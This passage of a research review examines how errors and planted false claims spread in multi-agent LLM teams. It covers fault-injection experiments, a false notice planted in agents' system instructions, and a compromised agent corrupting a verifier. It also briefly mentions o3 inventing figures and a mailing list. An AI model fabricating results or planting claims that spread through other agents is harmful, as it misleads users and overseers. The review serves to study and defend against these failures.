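They also tried two remedies. The *Challenger* is an addition to each agent's role that lets the agent question what the others send. The *Inspector* is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects errors. In Self-collaboration, a transformed coder reduced the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. Using both remedies together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

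That recovery requires a message to correct. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) tested the same pair of remedies with a newer model, GPT-4.1 mini, on building programs with graphical interfaces. Without faults, the team completed 68.1% of the tasks. It completed 47.4% when the researchers garbled agents' outputs by replacing, deleting and shuffling text, but only 4.5% when they shut agents down at random. The remedies identified 86% of the agents with garbled outputs and 24% of those shut down.

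Lee and colleagues' system starts a replacement when an agent stops responding, and it still completed 71.1% of the tasks after shutdowns. They designed both the system and the test, so an independent comparison would be useful. The difference between the two faults was also smaller for web applications, where the Challenger and Inspector completed 14.0% of tasks with garbled outputs and 5.7% after shutdowns, compared with 45.3% without faults.

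### When the planner is faulty too

In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, the faulty agent was always a worker, such as a coder, solver or debater. The judge in MAD was never faulty. The small loss in hierarchical teams therefore shows that they can tolerate a faulty subordinate, but it provides little evidence about how they handle a faulty leader.

In a further test with AgentVerse, the team scored 28 on the arithmetic questions without faults and 20 when AutoInject corrupted the solver's messages. Corrupting both the solver's and the critic's messages reduced the score to 14, and corrupting both the solver's and the planner's reduced it to 12. The researchers conclude that errors in the plan do the most damage, because every later step follows from it.

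However, these scores represent 14, 10, 7 and 6 correct answers out of 50, so the faulty planner led to one fewer correct answer than the faulty critic. The AutoTransform results support the conclusion more strongly. With that method, the team answered eight questions correctly when only the solver was faulty, seven when the solver and critic were, and one when the solver and planner were.

In programming tests with a single transformed agent, scores were also lower when the faulty agent gave the instructions than when it wrote the code. MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, the agent that hands out the work. Camel scored 29.3 with a faulty assistant, which writes the code, and 25.3 with a faulty user agent, which instructs the assistant.

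### What 17.2 measures

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They studied errors that the agents made on their own, rather than inserting errors. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, and a later version covers 260.

*Independent* agents work on the task without communicating, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them. In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. Agents in a *decentralised* team debate with each other, and *hybrid* teams combine an orchestrator with some direct messages between subagents. Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones.

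The 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent agents failed 17.2 times as often as a single agent. Across the four benchmarks in the original study, single agents completed 46.6% of the tasks and failed 53.4%, so even a system that failed every task would have failed only about 1.9 times as often.

The average success rates in the paper give the actual ratios, in the last column:

| Arrangement | Reported amplification | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent |
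|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

So centralised teams, with a reported amplification of 4.4, failed about as often as one agent working alone.

The later version separates two measures. *Task-level* amplification is the ratio of failure rates,

A = E(team) / E(single agent), where E = 1 − the share of tasks completed.

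Kim and colleagues put this at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 measure *trace-level* amplification, which they describe as the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents. They estimate it from the tokens in the logs.

This definition is hard to apply to agents that never communicate. In the researchers' classification of errors, independent agents had a coordination failure rate of 0% because they had nothing to coordinate. Nor can 17.2 be a ratio of total work, since independent agents used only 58% more tokens than a single agent, while centralised teams used 285% more.

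Kim and colleagues describe "unchecked error propagation" in independent teams. One agent's error can reach the combined output because the aggregator copies whatever it receives, but no other agent can adopt the error or build on it before the output is complete. These teams therefore fail to remove errors rather than amplifying them.

More direct measures in the same paper suggest a smaller effect. Independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors than single agents. Teams in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where the outputs were numbers in a regular format. Centralised teams also left out needed context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent agents. These results are decent evidence that checking helps, but by much less than a factor of 17.

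The trace-level figure does not predict performance well either. In a regression that also included measures such as efficiency and token use, it had no significant relationship with success (p = 0.66). The researchers accept that other coordination measures explain the differences better.

The figures 17.2 and 4.4 remain in the body of the later version but not in its abstract. The success rates given with them still match the averages for the four original benchmarks, although the later version uses six. Kim and colleagues therefore probably did not recalculate the figures, so repeating them in the later version shouldn't count as a replication.

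Other researchers can easily mistake the figures for failure ratios. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes them alongside a theorem about failure ratios. Suppose n agents each do a separate subtask, each independently makes an error with probability p, and any error spoils the whole result. The team then fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n times the failure rate of one agent. For example, four agents with a 5% error rate fail 18.5% of the time, or 3.7 times as often as one. A ratio of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents, but Kim and colleagues' main comparison used no more than four.

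The theorem also covers a hub that detects a share d of the errors. When errors are rare, such a hub reduces failures by a factor of about 1/(1 − d). The measured reduction in factual errors with an orchestrator was less than a third of the 74% detection rate that this formula implies if the factor is 3.9, the approximate ratio of 17.2 to 4.4.

Whether an orchestrator helped also depended on the task. In financial analysis, centralised teams scored 63.1% and single agents 34.9%. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, single agents scored 56.8%, centralised teams 28.2% and independent agents 17.0%. On a set of command-line tasks, independent agents (35.0%) did better than centralised teams (27.8%), but each combination attempted only 20 of these tasks.

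### A second route for the evidence

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged messages in transit without altering the agents. They used 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair, and three fairly recent models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two versions of Qwen. Some messages never arrived, while others arrived late, incomplete, out of date or with a changed meaning. The fault reached its target in 15,882 runs.

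All three topologies ran on the same software. In the chain, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and a final agent decides. The "flat" team is the same chain, except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the final agent, so it is far from a mesh. In the "hierarchical" team, a supervisor gives the task to one worker, receives the evidence and decides, so it is a star with only one worker.

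Flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of the runs with faults, chains in 3.3% and hierarchical teams in 3.2%. To see whether one type of task was responsible, the researchers left out each of the five types in turn. The advantage of flat over hierarchical teams ranged from 17.5 to 29.4 percentage points. The paper has percent signs on these figures, but they can't be relative increases, because an increase from 3.2% to 53.0% would be more than 1,500%.

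Even so, the gap between 3.2% and 53.0% is almost 50 points, well above that range. The choice of faults probably explains this. The flat team's second route begins only after the worker has produced its evidence, so faults at earlier stages affected both routes, and the flat team's advantage for those faults was never more than 0.7 points. Its advantage was 66.6 points when a message from the worker to the verifier went missing, and 41.3 points when the meaning of that message was altered.

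In the main experiment, five of the six fault types affected the worker's evidence. A separate comparison used two faults of that kind and three that occurred earlier, and the advantage averaged about 22 points across those five. The size of the advantage therefore depends heavily on where the researchers put the faults, and a deployed system may have a quite different mix.

The low success rates also reflect a strict test. In some tasks, a run succeeded only if the final answer was correct and the expected evidence had arrived to support it. One failed run gave the correct answer, but the verifier had accepted a message with three required fields missing. This rule is sensible for a study of unsupported claims, but it means that a 97% failure rate does not imply that 97% of the answers were wrong.

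The second route helped only when it carried an undamaged copy. In a smaller test, flat teams succeeded in all 18 runs when the fault affected only the worker's message to the verifier, but failed in all 18 when the same fault affected every route.

### What the agent in charge could compare

The studies tested different things under similar names:

| | Huang and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
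|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | One agent's role or messages | The agents' own work | Messages damaged in transit |
| Team with an agent in charge | A judge or critic who sees other agents' answers | An orchestrator with several subagents | A supervisor with one worker |
| Alternative | Agents who all talk to one another | Outputs joined without comparison | A chain with a second route |
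| Result | Smaller loss with an agent in charge (5.5 against 10.5 points) | Slightly fewer failures with an agent in charge (1.01 against 1.18 times a single agent's) | Far more success with a second route (53.0% against 3.2%) |

The type of fault may explain why they differ. A hub that checks what it receives can filter out wrong content, but it is a single point of failure when messages never arrive. Lee and colleagues' results support this distinction, since the Challenger and Inspector coped much better with garbled messages than with missing agents. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, too, the second route helped more when the evidence went missing than when its meaning changed.

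This explanation is incomplete, because the flat teams also had a large advantage when the message arrived with the wrong content. The supervisor could filter the message but had only one version of the evidence. MAD's judge had answers from two debaters, and the flat team's final agent had a second copy from the worker. In both experiments, the more resilient team was the one whose last agent could get a correct version from another source.

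It is still unclear whether a hub helps beyond this. To find out, researchers would have to give a star and a mesh the same number of workers and routes, damage or remove messages in both, and also make the hub faulty. Huang and colleagues came closest with their small star and mesh, but they tested only wrong content.

For fabricated results, it matters whether the second version is a copy or separate work. Zhou and colleagues excluded errors that arise in a model's own reasoning, so the worker's evidence was sound until the fault occurred. If the worker had fabricated the evidence, both routes would have carried the same fabrication, and the final agent might have taken the two copies as confirmation, as readers of circular reports do.

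To see what an extra route does in that case, suppose each route independently loses 10% of its messages and the worker invents its evidence in 2% of runs. With one route, nothing arrives in 10% of runs, and invented evidence arrives in 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8%. With two routes, nothing arrives in 1% of runs, and invented evidence arrives in 0.02 × 0.99 = 1.98%. The system looks much more reliable because total failures drop from 11.8% to about 3%, but it delivers slightly more invented evidence, which rises from about a sixth of the failures to two thirds.

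Zhou and colleagues found a similar shift. They call a failure *silent* if the run continues without any immediate sign of trouble. Silent failures occurred in 17.6% of runs in the chains and 16.6% in the flat teams. But the flat teams had far fewer failures of other kinds, so silent ones made up 51.6% of their failures, compared with 18.6% in the chains.

Querying the source again works better than sending another copy. In some website administration tasks, the agents looked up information repeatedly, so a run could still succeed after a result was lost. Of 110 runs with DeepSeek in which such a result went missing, the agents received a later table in 82, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. In the bus example, the equivalent would be a second query to the vehicle registry. A second researcher agent could make that query, but it might invent a figure too.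 A later section discusses how often different models make the same mistake.

To avoid repeating every lookup, Zhou and colleagues tested a version that fetched the evidence again only if a check found it incomplete or inconsistent. On the forum tasks, this raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% when part of a message was missing, and from 33.3% to 77.8% when its meaning had changed. Without any faults, the rate was also 77.8%. In other runs without faults, this version made 13% to 15% fewer requests than one that always fetched the evidence twice. However, a complete and consistent record that the worker had made up would pass the check, so this version would not fetch the evidence again.

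## One false claim planted in six agent frameworks

The experiments with faulty agents mostly measured how much worse a team's final answer became, which does not show how many agents accepted the error or in what order. Xie and colleagues instead planted a single false claim in teams built with six *frameworks*, which are software packages for assembling agents, and recorded at each step which agents had adopted it (their definition of adoption is in the opening section). In five of the six, the claim reached every agent in every run.

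### An outdated notice

The claim was a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved. It was not a fabricated result, but an agent that gets such a notice from another agent has as little evidence for it as for an invented figure. Xie and colleagues planted the error because spontaneous errors occur too irregularly to compare across systems.

They put the notice at the start of the entry agent's *system-level instructions*, the text where a developer sets out an agent's role and how it should behave. The entry agent was the first agent in a chain and, it seems, the hub in a star. The other agents could learn of the notice only from messages and shared documents.

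LangChain and MetaGPT arranged their agents in chains. Agents with roles such as product manager, architect, engineer and reviewer worked in a fixed order, and each could read the earlier agents' output. LangGraph and CrewAI used stars, while AutoGen and Camel used meshes, in which all the agents read one shared conversation.

Software searched each agent's output for the planted claim, and a filter excluded outputs that rejected it. Each agent was therefore counted as either adopting the claim or not. This measure is cruder than Xie and colleagues' definition of adoption. A search for the claim's wording would miss an agent that relied on the notice without repeating it, like the writer in the bus example. It would also count an agent as having adopted the claim if it mentioned the notice without taking a position.

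### Reviewers did not stop it

| Framework | Topology | Agents | Average share that had adopted the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| Camel | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

The five frameworks with a result of 100% reached it in every run, so no agent in them resisted the claim. LangChain's result had a standard deviation of 22.1 percentage points, so in some of its runs the claim must have stopped partway or an agent must have left it out.

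In the chains, the claim spread one agent at a time. In LangGraph, it reached most of the team by the second step, once the hub had passed it to the workers. The meshes were about as fast, but they had only three agents, so the claim reached everyone once two more agents adopted it. A fair comparison of speed would need teams of equal size.

The teams included agents that reviewed the work. AutoGen's reviewer read the whole conversation, and LangChain's came last and could read everything before it. CrewAI's reviewer had less information because it answered to the manager and did not read the other workers' messages directly.

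To reject the notice, a reviewer would have needed to know where the data was. Comparing the code with the design would not expose the error, because both could use the old address. The results are good evidence that giving an agent the title of reviewer doesn't protect a team. They are weaker evidence about a reviewer that is able and instructed to look up the current data source.

### Planting the claim in the hub or in a worker

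Xie and colleagues also varied where the claim started in the two star-shaped frameworks. It reached 100% of agents in both when planted in the hub, but only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when planted in a worker. They conclude that LangGraph's supervisor acts as a barrier between workers, because a worker's claim can reach the rest of the team only if the supervisor adopts it first.

The low rates may have another cause. In a team of four, a single adopter is 25% of the agents, so the average could not be as low as 9.7% if the worker with the planted notice always adopted it and was counted. Perhaps the worker often did its task without mentioning the notice, or the supervisor never called on that worker. Xie and colleagues may also have left the starting agent out of the count. In the first two cases, many of the claims would never have left the worker, so the supervisor would have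 had nothing to filter.

Even so, the gap between hub and worker is large, and it adds to the previous section's findings on faulty leaders. In the hierarchical teams that Huang and colleagues tested, the lead agent could compare answers from several agents below it. No agent in these stars could check the hub in a similar way. The hub's workers received the notice as part of an assignment, and most agents accept the terms of an assignment without question.

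### An equation for the spread

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with an equation like those that epidemiologists use for infections. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t, and let aᵢⱼ be 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 if it does not. Two further numbers describe how the agents behave:

- β (beta) is the probability that an agent adopts the claim in a round because of one colleague that holds it.
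- δ (delta) is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round.

Agent i escapes adopting the claim from agent j with probability 1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t). To escape altogether, it has to escape from every agent that it reads, so these probabilities are multiplied together. The probability that at least one colleague convinces it is

qᵢ(t) = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t)).

With β = 0.37, one colleague that holds the claim convinces a reader 37% of the time. Two colleagues raise the probability to 1 − 0.63² = 60%, and three raise it to 75%. The formula counts every message as a separate chance to be convinced, even if they all repeat the same original. It would suit an agent that mistakes copies for independent reports, as people do in circular reporting, but not one that recognises the copies.

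In the next round, the agents that hold the claim are those that had it and kept it, together with those that did not have it and have now adopted it:

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))qᵢ(t).

At the very beginning, all the probabilities are small. Products of two small numbers are then negligible, and the equation simplifies to

sᵢ(t + 1) ≈ (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + β Σⱼ aᵢⱼsⱼ(t).

The numbers aᵢⱼ form a table, the matrix A, which records who reads whom. For certain patterns of probabilities across the agents, applying A simply multiplies the whole pattern by one number, called an *eigenvalue*. The largest eigenvalue in magnitude is the *spectral radius*, written ρ(A). The pattern that belongs to it changes each round by a factor of

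1 − δ + βρ(A),

and this factor is greater than 1 exactly when βρ(A) > δ. Under this condition, a claim that starts small grows.

In a mesh of four agents, each agent reads the other three. If every agent has the same small probability s of holding the claim, the probabilities for those three add up to 3s, so ρ(A) = 3. *Epidemics models in Networks* gives the general rule that ρ is k in a connected network where everyone has k neighbours, and √m in a star with m outer members.

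Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for a mesh, which gives a growth factor of 1 − 0.025 + 0.37 × 3 = 2.085. One agent with the claim becomes about 2.1 after a round. The growth factor describes only this early spread, because the number cannot double again when only two agents are left to convince. For the next round, the full equation gives about 3.0 adopters out of four.

In this example, agents that drop the claim more readily would not prevent the early growth. Since δ is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, and βρ(A) is already 1.11. Agents would have to adopt the claim less often in the first place. With δ at 0.025, β would need to fall below about 0.008. (A later section takes up two related parts of the paper, on late corrections and on a defence that records where each claim came from.)

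*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) credits the condition to a 2003 paper on epidemics in networks. Jamshidi uses a similar threshold for unsupported claims. Both models draw on epidemiology, so their agreement isn't separate evidence that agents behave this way.

### How well the equation fits

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran a different experiment with teams of five agents. They replaced the notice with a random codeword unrelated to the task and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. They ran each topology 20 times, with five rounds per run. The spectral radius in the table follows from the links they describe and the rule in *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025).

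| Topology | β | δ | ρ(A) | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92.0% |
| Chain with random return links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.7 | 82.3% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98.2% |

The fitted curves typically miss the observed averages by 3 to 7 percentage points. This is close, but the test is easy because each curve has two adjustable numbers and only four points to match, and the researchers chose those numbers to fit the same runs. Copying a codeword is also much less than adopting a false claim, since an agent can repeat a meaningless tag without believing it or using it.

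A harder test would be to estimate β in one topology and use it to predict the results in another. The table suggests the prediction would be inaccurate, because β is 0.92 in the chain and 0.37 in the mesh. An agent in a mesh has more messages to read, so each may influence it less. The calculation for four agents above used the β from a mesh of five, so the true value for four could be higher.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) proves for a similar model that extra links do not affect the threshold if each sender divides a fixed amount of influence among its readers. If every link has the same strength regardless of how many there are, extra links make early growth more likely. The fits from Xie and colleagues look more like the first case. The mesh has 20 one-way links and the star has 8, but their βρ(A) values are similar, at 1.48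 for the mesh and 1.34 for the star.

### A chain that should have been safe

The threshold fails most clearly on the one-way chain, where Xie and colleagues linked each agent only to the next. Each application of the chain's matrix A moves the claim one place down, and after five moves nothing remains, so ρ(A) is 0. The condition βρ(A) > δ becomes 0 > 0.005, which is false. The claim should therefore fade, but 92% of the agents had the codeword by the last round.

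The full equation allows this. If the first agent certainly holds the claim, the fifth has a probability of 0.92⁴, or 72%, of holding it four rounds later. The threshold concerns only whether the claim can sustain itself indefinitely, so it doesn't predict how far the claim travels. In a one-way chain, no agent writes back to the first, so once the first agent drops the claim, nothing restores it. But with δ = 0.005, the first agent would have an even chance of still holding the claim after 138 rounds, and the runs lasted only five.

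Researchers know this behaviour from other networks. According to *The connection between non-normality and trophic coherence in directed graphs* (2024), an epidemic or rumour on a strongly one-directional network may reach most of the system before it disappears. *What R_0 Deletes* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a single case leads to 2.6 in the next generation, then 2.16 and 1.48, although the long-run measure is only 0.6. According to the same paper, real human contact networks rarely show such large bursts. LangChain and MetaGPT are extreme cases of one-directional networks, because work in their pipelines only moves forward.

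The chain with return links raises another doubt. Xie and colleagues gave each neighbouring pair a 30% chance of a link back. One return link is enough to raise ρ(A) from 0 to 1, which changes the prediction from fading to growth. Yet the codeword reached fewer agents than in the one-way chain. With only 20 runs, the difference could be due to chance. There was also a 24% probability (0.7⁴) that the draw produced no return links.

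The equation is even less accurate about the difference between hub and worker. With the star's fitted values and four agents, it predicts that after three rounds a claim reaches 97% of the team if it starts in the hub and 88% if it starts in a worker. The measured rates were 100% for the hub and 9.7% and 15.9% for workers. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to the hub's greater weight in the dominant pattern of spread, but in a four-agent star that weight is only √3, or about 1.7, times a worker's, while the measured hub rate was 10.3 and 6.3 times the worker rates.

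A likely reason is that β is the same in both directions. A worker may almost always accept what the hub says, while the hub often ignores what a worker says. The fitting procedure could not have detected this difference, because it started every agent at the same average probability instead of starting the claim in one place.

Ranking topologies by spectral radius can also mislead when agents make new errors along the way. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, used a related measure that rated a chain of 12 agents as the most stable of three designs. They then had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, update a short record 12 times. Over 100 runs of each design, the chain accumulated the most error, averaging 2,094 compared with 1,241 for a mesh and 1,184 for a star. Each agent in the chain passed on its own small deviation, while the other designs combined four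 versions at every step. These errors were numerical slips rather than a single planted claim.

A small team also doesn't switch abruptly from safe to unsafe at the threshold. Niu and colleagues simulated networks of 32 agents and counted an outbreak when a claim reached at least seven of them. At one setting, where their equivalent of the growth measure was 0.64, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs. When they added links to raise the measure to 1.20, outbreaks occurred in 19.6% of runs. Most claims still died out early. Xie and colleagues describe their indicator as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

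### Instructions and colleagues' claims

The 100% results should be read with caution, mainly because the claim started in the entry agent's system-level instructions. Developers train language models to follow such instructions and usually to prioritize them over other text. When the entry agent repeated the notice, it was doing what its developer had apparently asked, so its adoption of the claim doesn't show that it is easily misled.

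The other agents adopted a claim they received from another agent, which is evidence about handoffs. But the experiment probably overstates how far a figure that an agent invented itself would spread. The source agent's instructions stay in its context at every step, so a correction from another agent would have had to compete with them. In a chain, the entry agent also writes the requirements or plan that all the others work from. An agent that invents a figure may mention it only once, with some hesitation, and a later agent may drop it, as the next section describes.

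Another test by Xie and colleagues supports this suspicion. They inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it reached the team's final product. With plain wording, it did so in at most 11.7% of runs for 17 of the 18 combinations of framework and task. The exception was MetaGPT on maths problems, at 46.7%. The comparison is imperfect because this claim was malicious and the test measured the final product instead of the share of agents affected. More persuasive wording also raised the rates sharply in most frameworks, so an ordinary message can still cause serious harm.

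Niu and colleagues also found much less adoption in their experiment with real agents. They connected six copies of the model grok-4.3 in three ways, so that each agent had two, four or five neighbours, and gave them 36 invented questions with two possible answers. One agent started with a false claim. On average, a third of its neighbours adopted it, regardless of how many it had. The average number of first adopters therefore rose from 0.67 with two neighbours to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five.

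For 12 of the questions, the researchers let the exchange run to its end. The claim reached 20% of the other agents in the sparsest network and 33% in the two denser ones. All six agents were copies of one model, so an average of a third could mean that each neighbour decided independently whether to accept the claim, or that all of them accepted it on the same few questions. The equation from Xie and colleagues assumes independent decisions, and its predictions for a single run would be wrong in the second case.

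The difference between a third and 100% could have several causes. The questions were self-contained, so the agents may have been able to work out the answers themselves, whereas reasoning alone would not reveal where a data source had moved. The models and prompts also differed. Researchers could separate these causes by planting the same notice in the entry agent's instructions in some runs and in a worker's message in others, and by giving only half the teams access to the current data source.

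Some invented claims carry the authority of an instruction, as o3's mailing list did in AI Village. In a star topology, the hub can turn an invented claim into an assignment for every worker at once, so checking assignments is at least as important as checking the results workers return.

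## Chains of models that rewrite each other's text

The agents in the last section had separate jobs and mostly built on one another's work. If each model instead rewrites the previous model's whole answer, it can also change or drop a false claim. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports the main evidence that this reduces errors. It uses "hallucination" to mean any false or unsupported statement, so its results cover ordinary mistakes as well as fabricated results.

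### Three models in a row

The researchers ran 500 cascades on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Half had two models and half had three. Each later model received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer.

Every answer got a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. In chains of three, the average fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In chains of two, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

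Factual accuracy, a separate measure of agreement with reference facts, also fell in the chains of three, from 0.789 to 0.769. A model that retrieved documents before answering had a worse hallucination score (0.352) than the chains but better accuracy (0.815). Whether the chains helped therefore depends on the measure used.

Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims by matching each one with the most similar claim in the next answer. On average, the next model corrected 35.2% of the claims they tracked and weakened 19.4%. It kept the error in 21.3% and made it worse in 7.3%. Another 11.4% disappeared, which for a fabricated result is as good as correction, and 3.8% were true claims that the next model distorted or needlessly removed. The labels are based on changes in the same hallucination score, so they don't independently confirm it.

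The design also included planted errors and chains of five and seven models. The planted errors would have shown directly whether a known false claim survives, but the paper gives no results for either test.

### Which model wrote last

The first answers in all 500 cascades averaged 0.4176, which is also the average for everything GPT-5.3 wrote. The last answers in the chains of three averaged 0.2724, exactly the average for LLaMA-3-70B. Apparently, GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third. The score may therefore have fallen because the model changed rather than because of the rewriting.

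A further test put the three models in all six possible orders. The final score was 0.263 or 0.271 when LLaMA wrote last, and 0.326 or 0.338 when GPT-5.3 did. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it wrote first, so reading two earlier answers seems to have lowered its score by 0.08 to 0.09, a little over half of the fall in the main experiment. Its accuracy hardly changed (0.792 when first, 0.789 or 0.791 when last), which suggests that the loss of accuracy there also came mostly from switching to LLaMA.

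These results reveal little about longer chains. The score fell by about 0.071 at the first handoff and 0.079 at the second, although the paper's equations imply that each added model changes the score by less than the one before, so that it levels off. Because each position used a different model, the results don't show whether a fourth model would help.

### How the score works

To score an answer, a language model splits it into claims small enough to check, and a set of rules removes duplicates and fragments. Software then turns each claim into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for a set of reference facts about the topic. Let s be the similarity between the claim and the closest reference fact, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 that they are unrelated. Let ψ (psi) measure how much the claim resembles known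 kinds of hallucination. The rule-based score is

r = ((1 − s) + λψ) / (1 + λ),

where λ (lambda) sets how much ψ counts. A model judge separately estimates how likely the claim is to belong to each of five categories, such as "factually correct" and "fabricated fact", and these probabilities give a second score. The final score combines the two, averaged over all the claims in the answer. The rule-based part counts for more when the claims are consistently close to the reference facts.

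The result is not the share of claims that are false, because ψ is 0.5 even for a claim whose embedding is unrelated to any known hallucination. With λ = 1, such a claim gets a rule-based score of (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25 if it matches a reference fact perfectly, and 0.75 if it has nothing in common with any of them.

Vaguer text can therefore score better. Suppose an answer about the Roman Empire makes four claims, which score 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.70, an average of 0.40 (lower is better). The last claim is a true but obscure detail that the reference facts don't mention. If the next model deletes it, the average improves to 0.30, even though the deletion removed a fact and fixed no error. Replacing the detail with a general remark close to a reference fact would have a similar effect. Shortening an answer doesn't by itself improve the score, because deleting a low-scoring claim raises the average.

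The similarity measure may also miss a reversed meaning. "Photosynthesis takes in carbon dioxide and releases oxygen" has the same words as the false statement that it takes in oxygen and releases carbon dioxide. The formula finds the closest reference fact without checking whether the claim agrees with it. The embeddings determine how far apart the two sentences are, and ψ and the judge must catch any errors the similarity measure misses.

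The judge's prompt includes the claim and its context but no reference facts, so the judge has to rely largely on what it learned in training. If it learned the same misconception as the models that wrote the answer, it would probably accept the error. Jamshidi and colleagues mention this risk when discussing other work, but they do not name their judge or report how often it agreed with people.

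They also tested what each part of the method contributes. When they removed the step that splits text into claims, the hallucination score rose from 0.272 to 0.338, which they present as a loss of performance. But that step is only used for scoring and doesn't affect what the models write, so the rise may only reflect the change in how the score was calculated.

### Retelling the same text

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) counted which facts survive repeated rewriting. In *Lost Before Translation*, they had Gemini 3.0 Flash retell a 195-word news article 100 times in a row. Each call received only the previous version and an instruction to "share the important parts". Of 26 details in the article, 8.8 survived on average, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The text shrank to about 50 words, but its similarity to the original only fell to about 0.78, so a text can still score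 fairly high on similarity after losing two thirds of its facts.

How long a detail lasted depended on its type. The name of the city survived in every chain, and amounts of money usually did too. Percentages and quotations tended to disappear within a few steps, and hedges such as "likely to increase" often disappeared at the first step. The model could not check any of these details, so it would probably have dropped an invented percentage and kept an invented budget in the same way.

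Losing the hedges is especially risky for fabricated results, because a later version may keep a guessed number but drop the label marking it as a guess, as Tekofsky suspected happened with o3's placeholders. In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten texts that ranged from very tentative to extremely assertive. After 100 retellings, all ten had a similar, moderately confident tone. People who read relayed texts found them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

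Models can pass on almost all the facts in a text if their instructions require it. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave models short work briefs with 12 facts each and told them to reissue the complete brief. After six steps with DeepSeek V4 Flash, at least 97.3% of the facts remained in every message format. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, between 61% and 82% remained. Zeng concludes that heavy losses require either a weak model or a task that changes the content. The contrast with the news article fits this conclusion, although the two experiments used different models and texts.

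Faithful copying also preserves errors. In chains run on the small model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third step. The wrong name was still there three steps later in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The right name survived about as often (86% to 100%) in matching chains without the change. Zeng detected no damage to the other 11 facts, but for free prose the data cannot rule out a loss of up to 13 percentage points. Nothing else in the brief depended on the name, so an error that other facts relied on might have spread further.

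Rewriting can also create false claims. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, the lorry had become a bus. After 50, the story included an explosion, and after 100, it had a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation. On news articles, the Llama model lost accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. These models are small and now old, so the example mainly shows how a series of mistranslations can introduce an event that never happened.

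According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), when a model repeatedly rewrites a text and always picks the most probable next word, the text typically settles into one version or cycles through a few. A stable version can be false, and further rewriting by the same model would not correct it.

### Six models over several rounds

In the companion paper, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi studied a network in which agents answer a question, read their neighbours' answers and try again. The probability that one agent adopts another's claim is

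P = σ(β₁c − β₂D + β₃S),

where c is the confidence of the agent making the claim, D is how much the two agents disagree and S is the sender's influence in the network. The function σ (sigma) converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the β values are weights. Whether the claim is true does not enter the formula. Adding up these probabilities for each receiver and averaging over the agents gives a *reproduction number*, named after the measure for infections. Above 1, false claims are supposed to multiply.

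Six agents, based on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Without an attack, the share of false claims stayed at about 0.6%. When one compromised agent planted false claims, the share rose from 8.2% in the first round to 14.6% in the fifth. When the attacker corrupted the component that verifies claims, the share rose from 8.9% to 16.4%.

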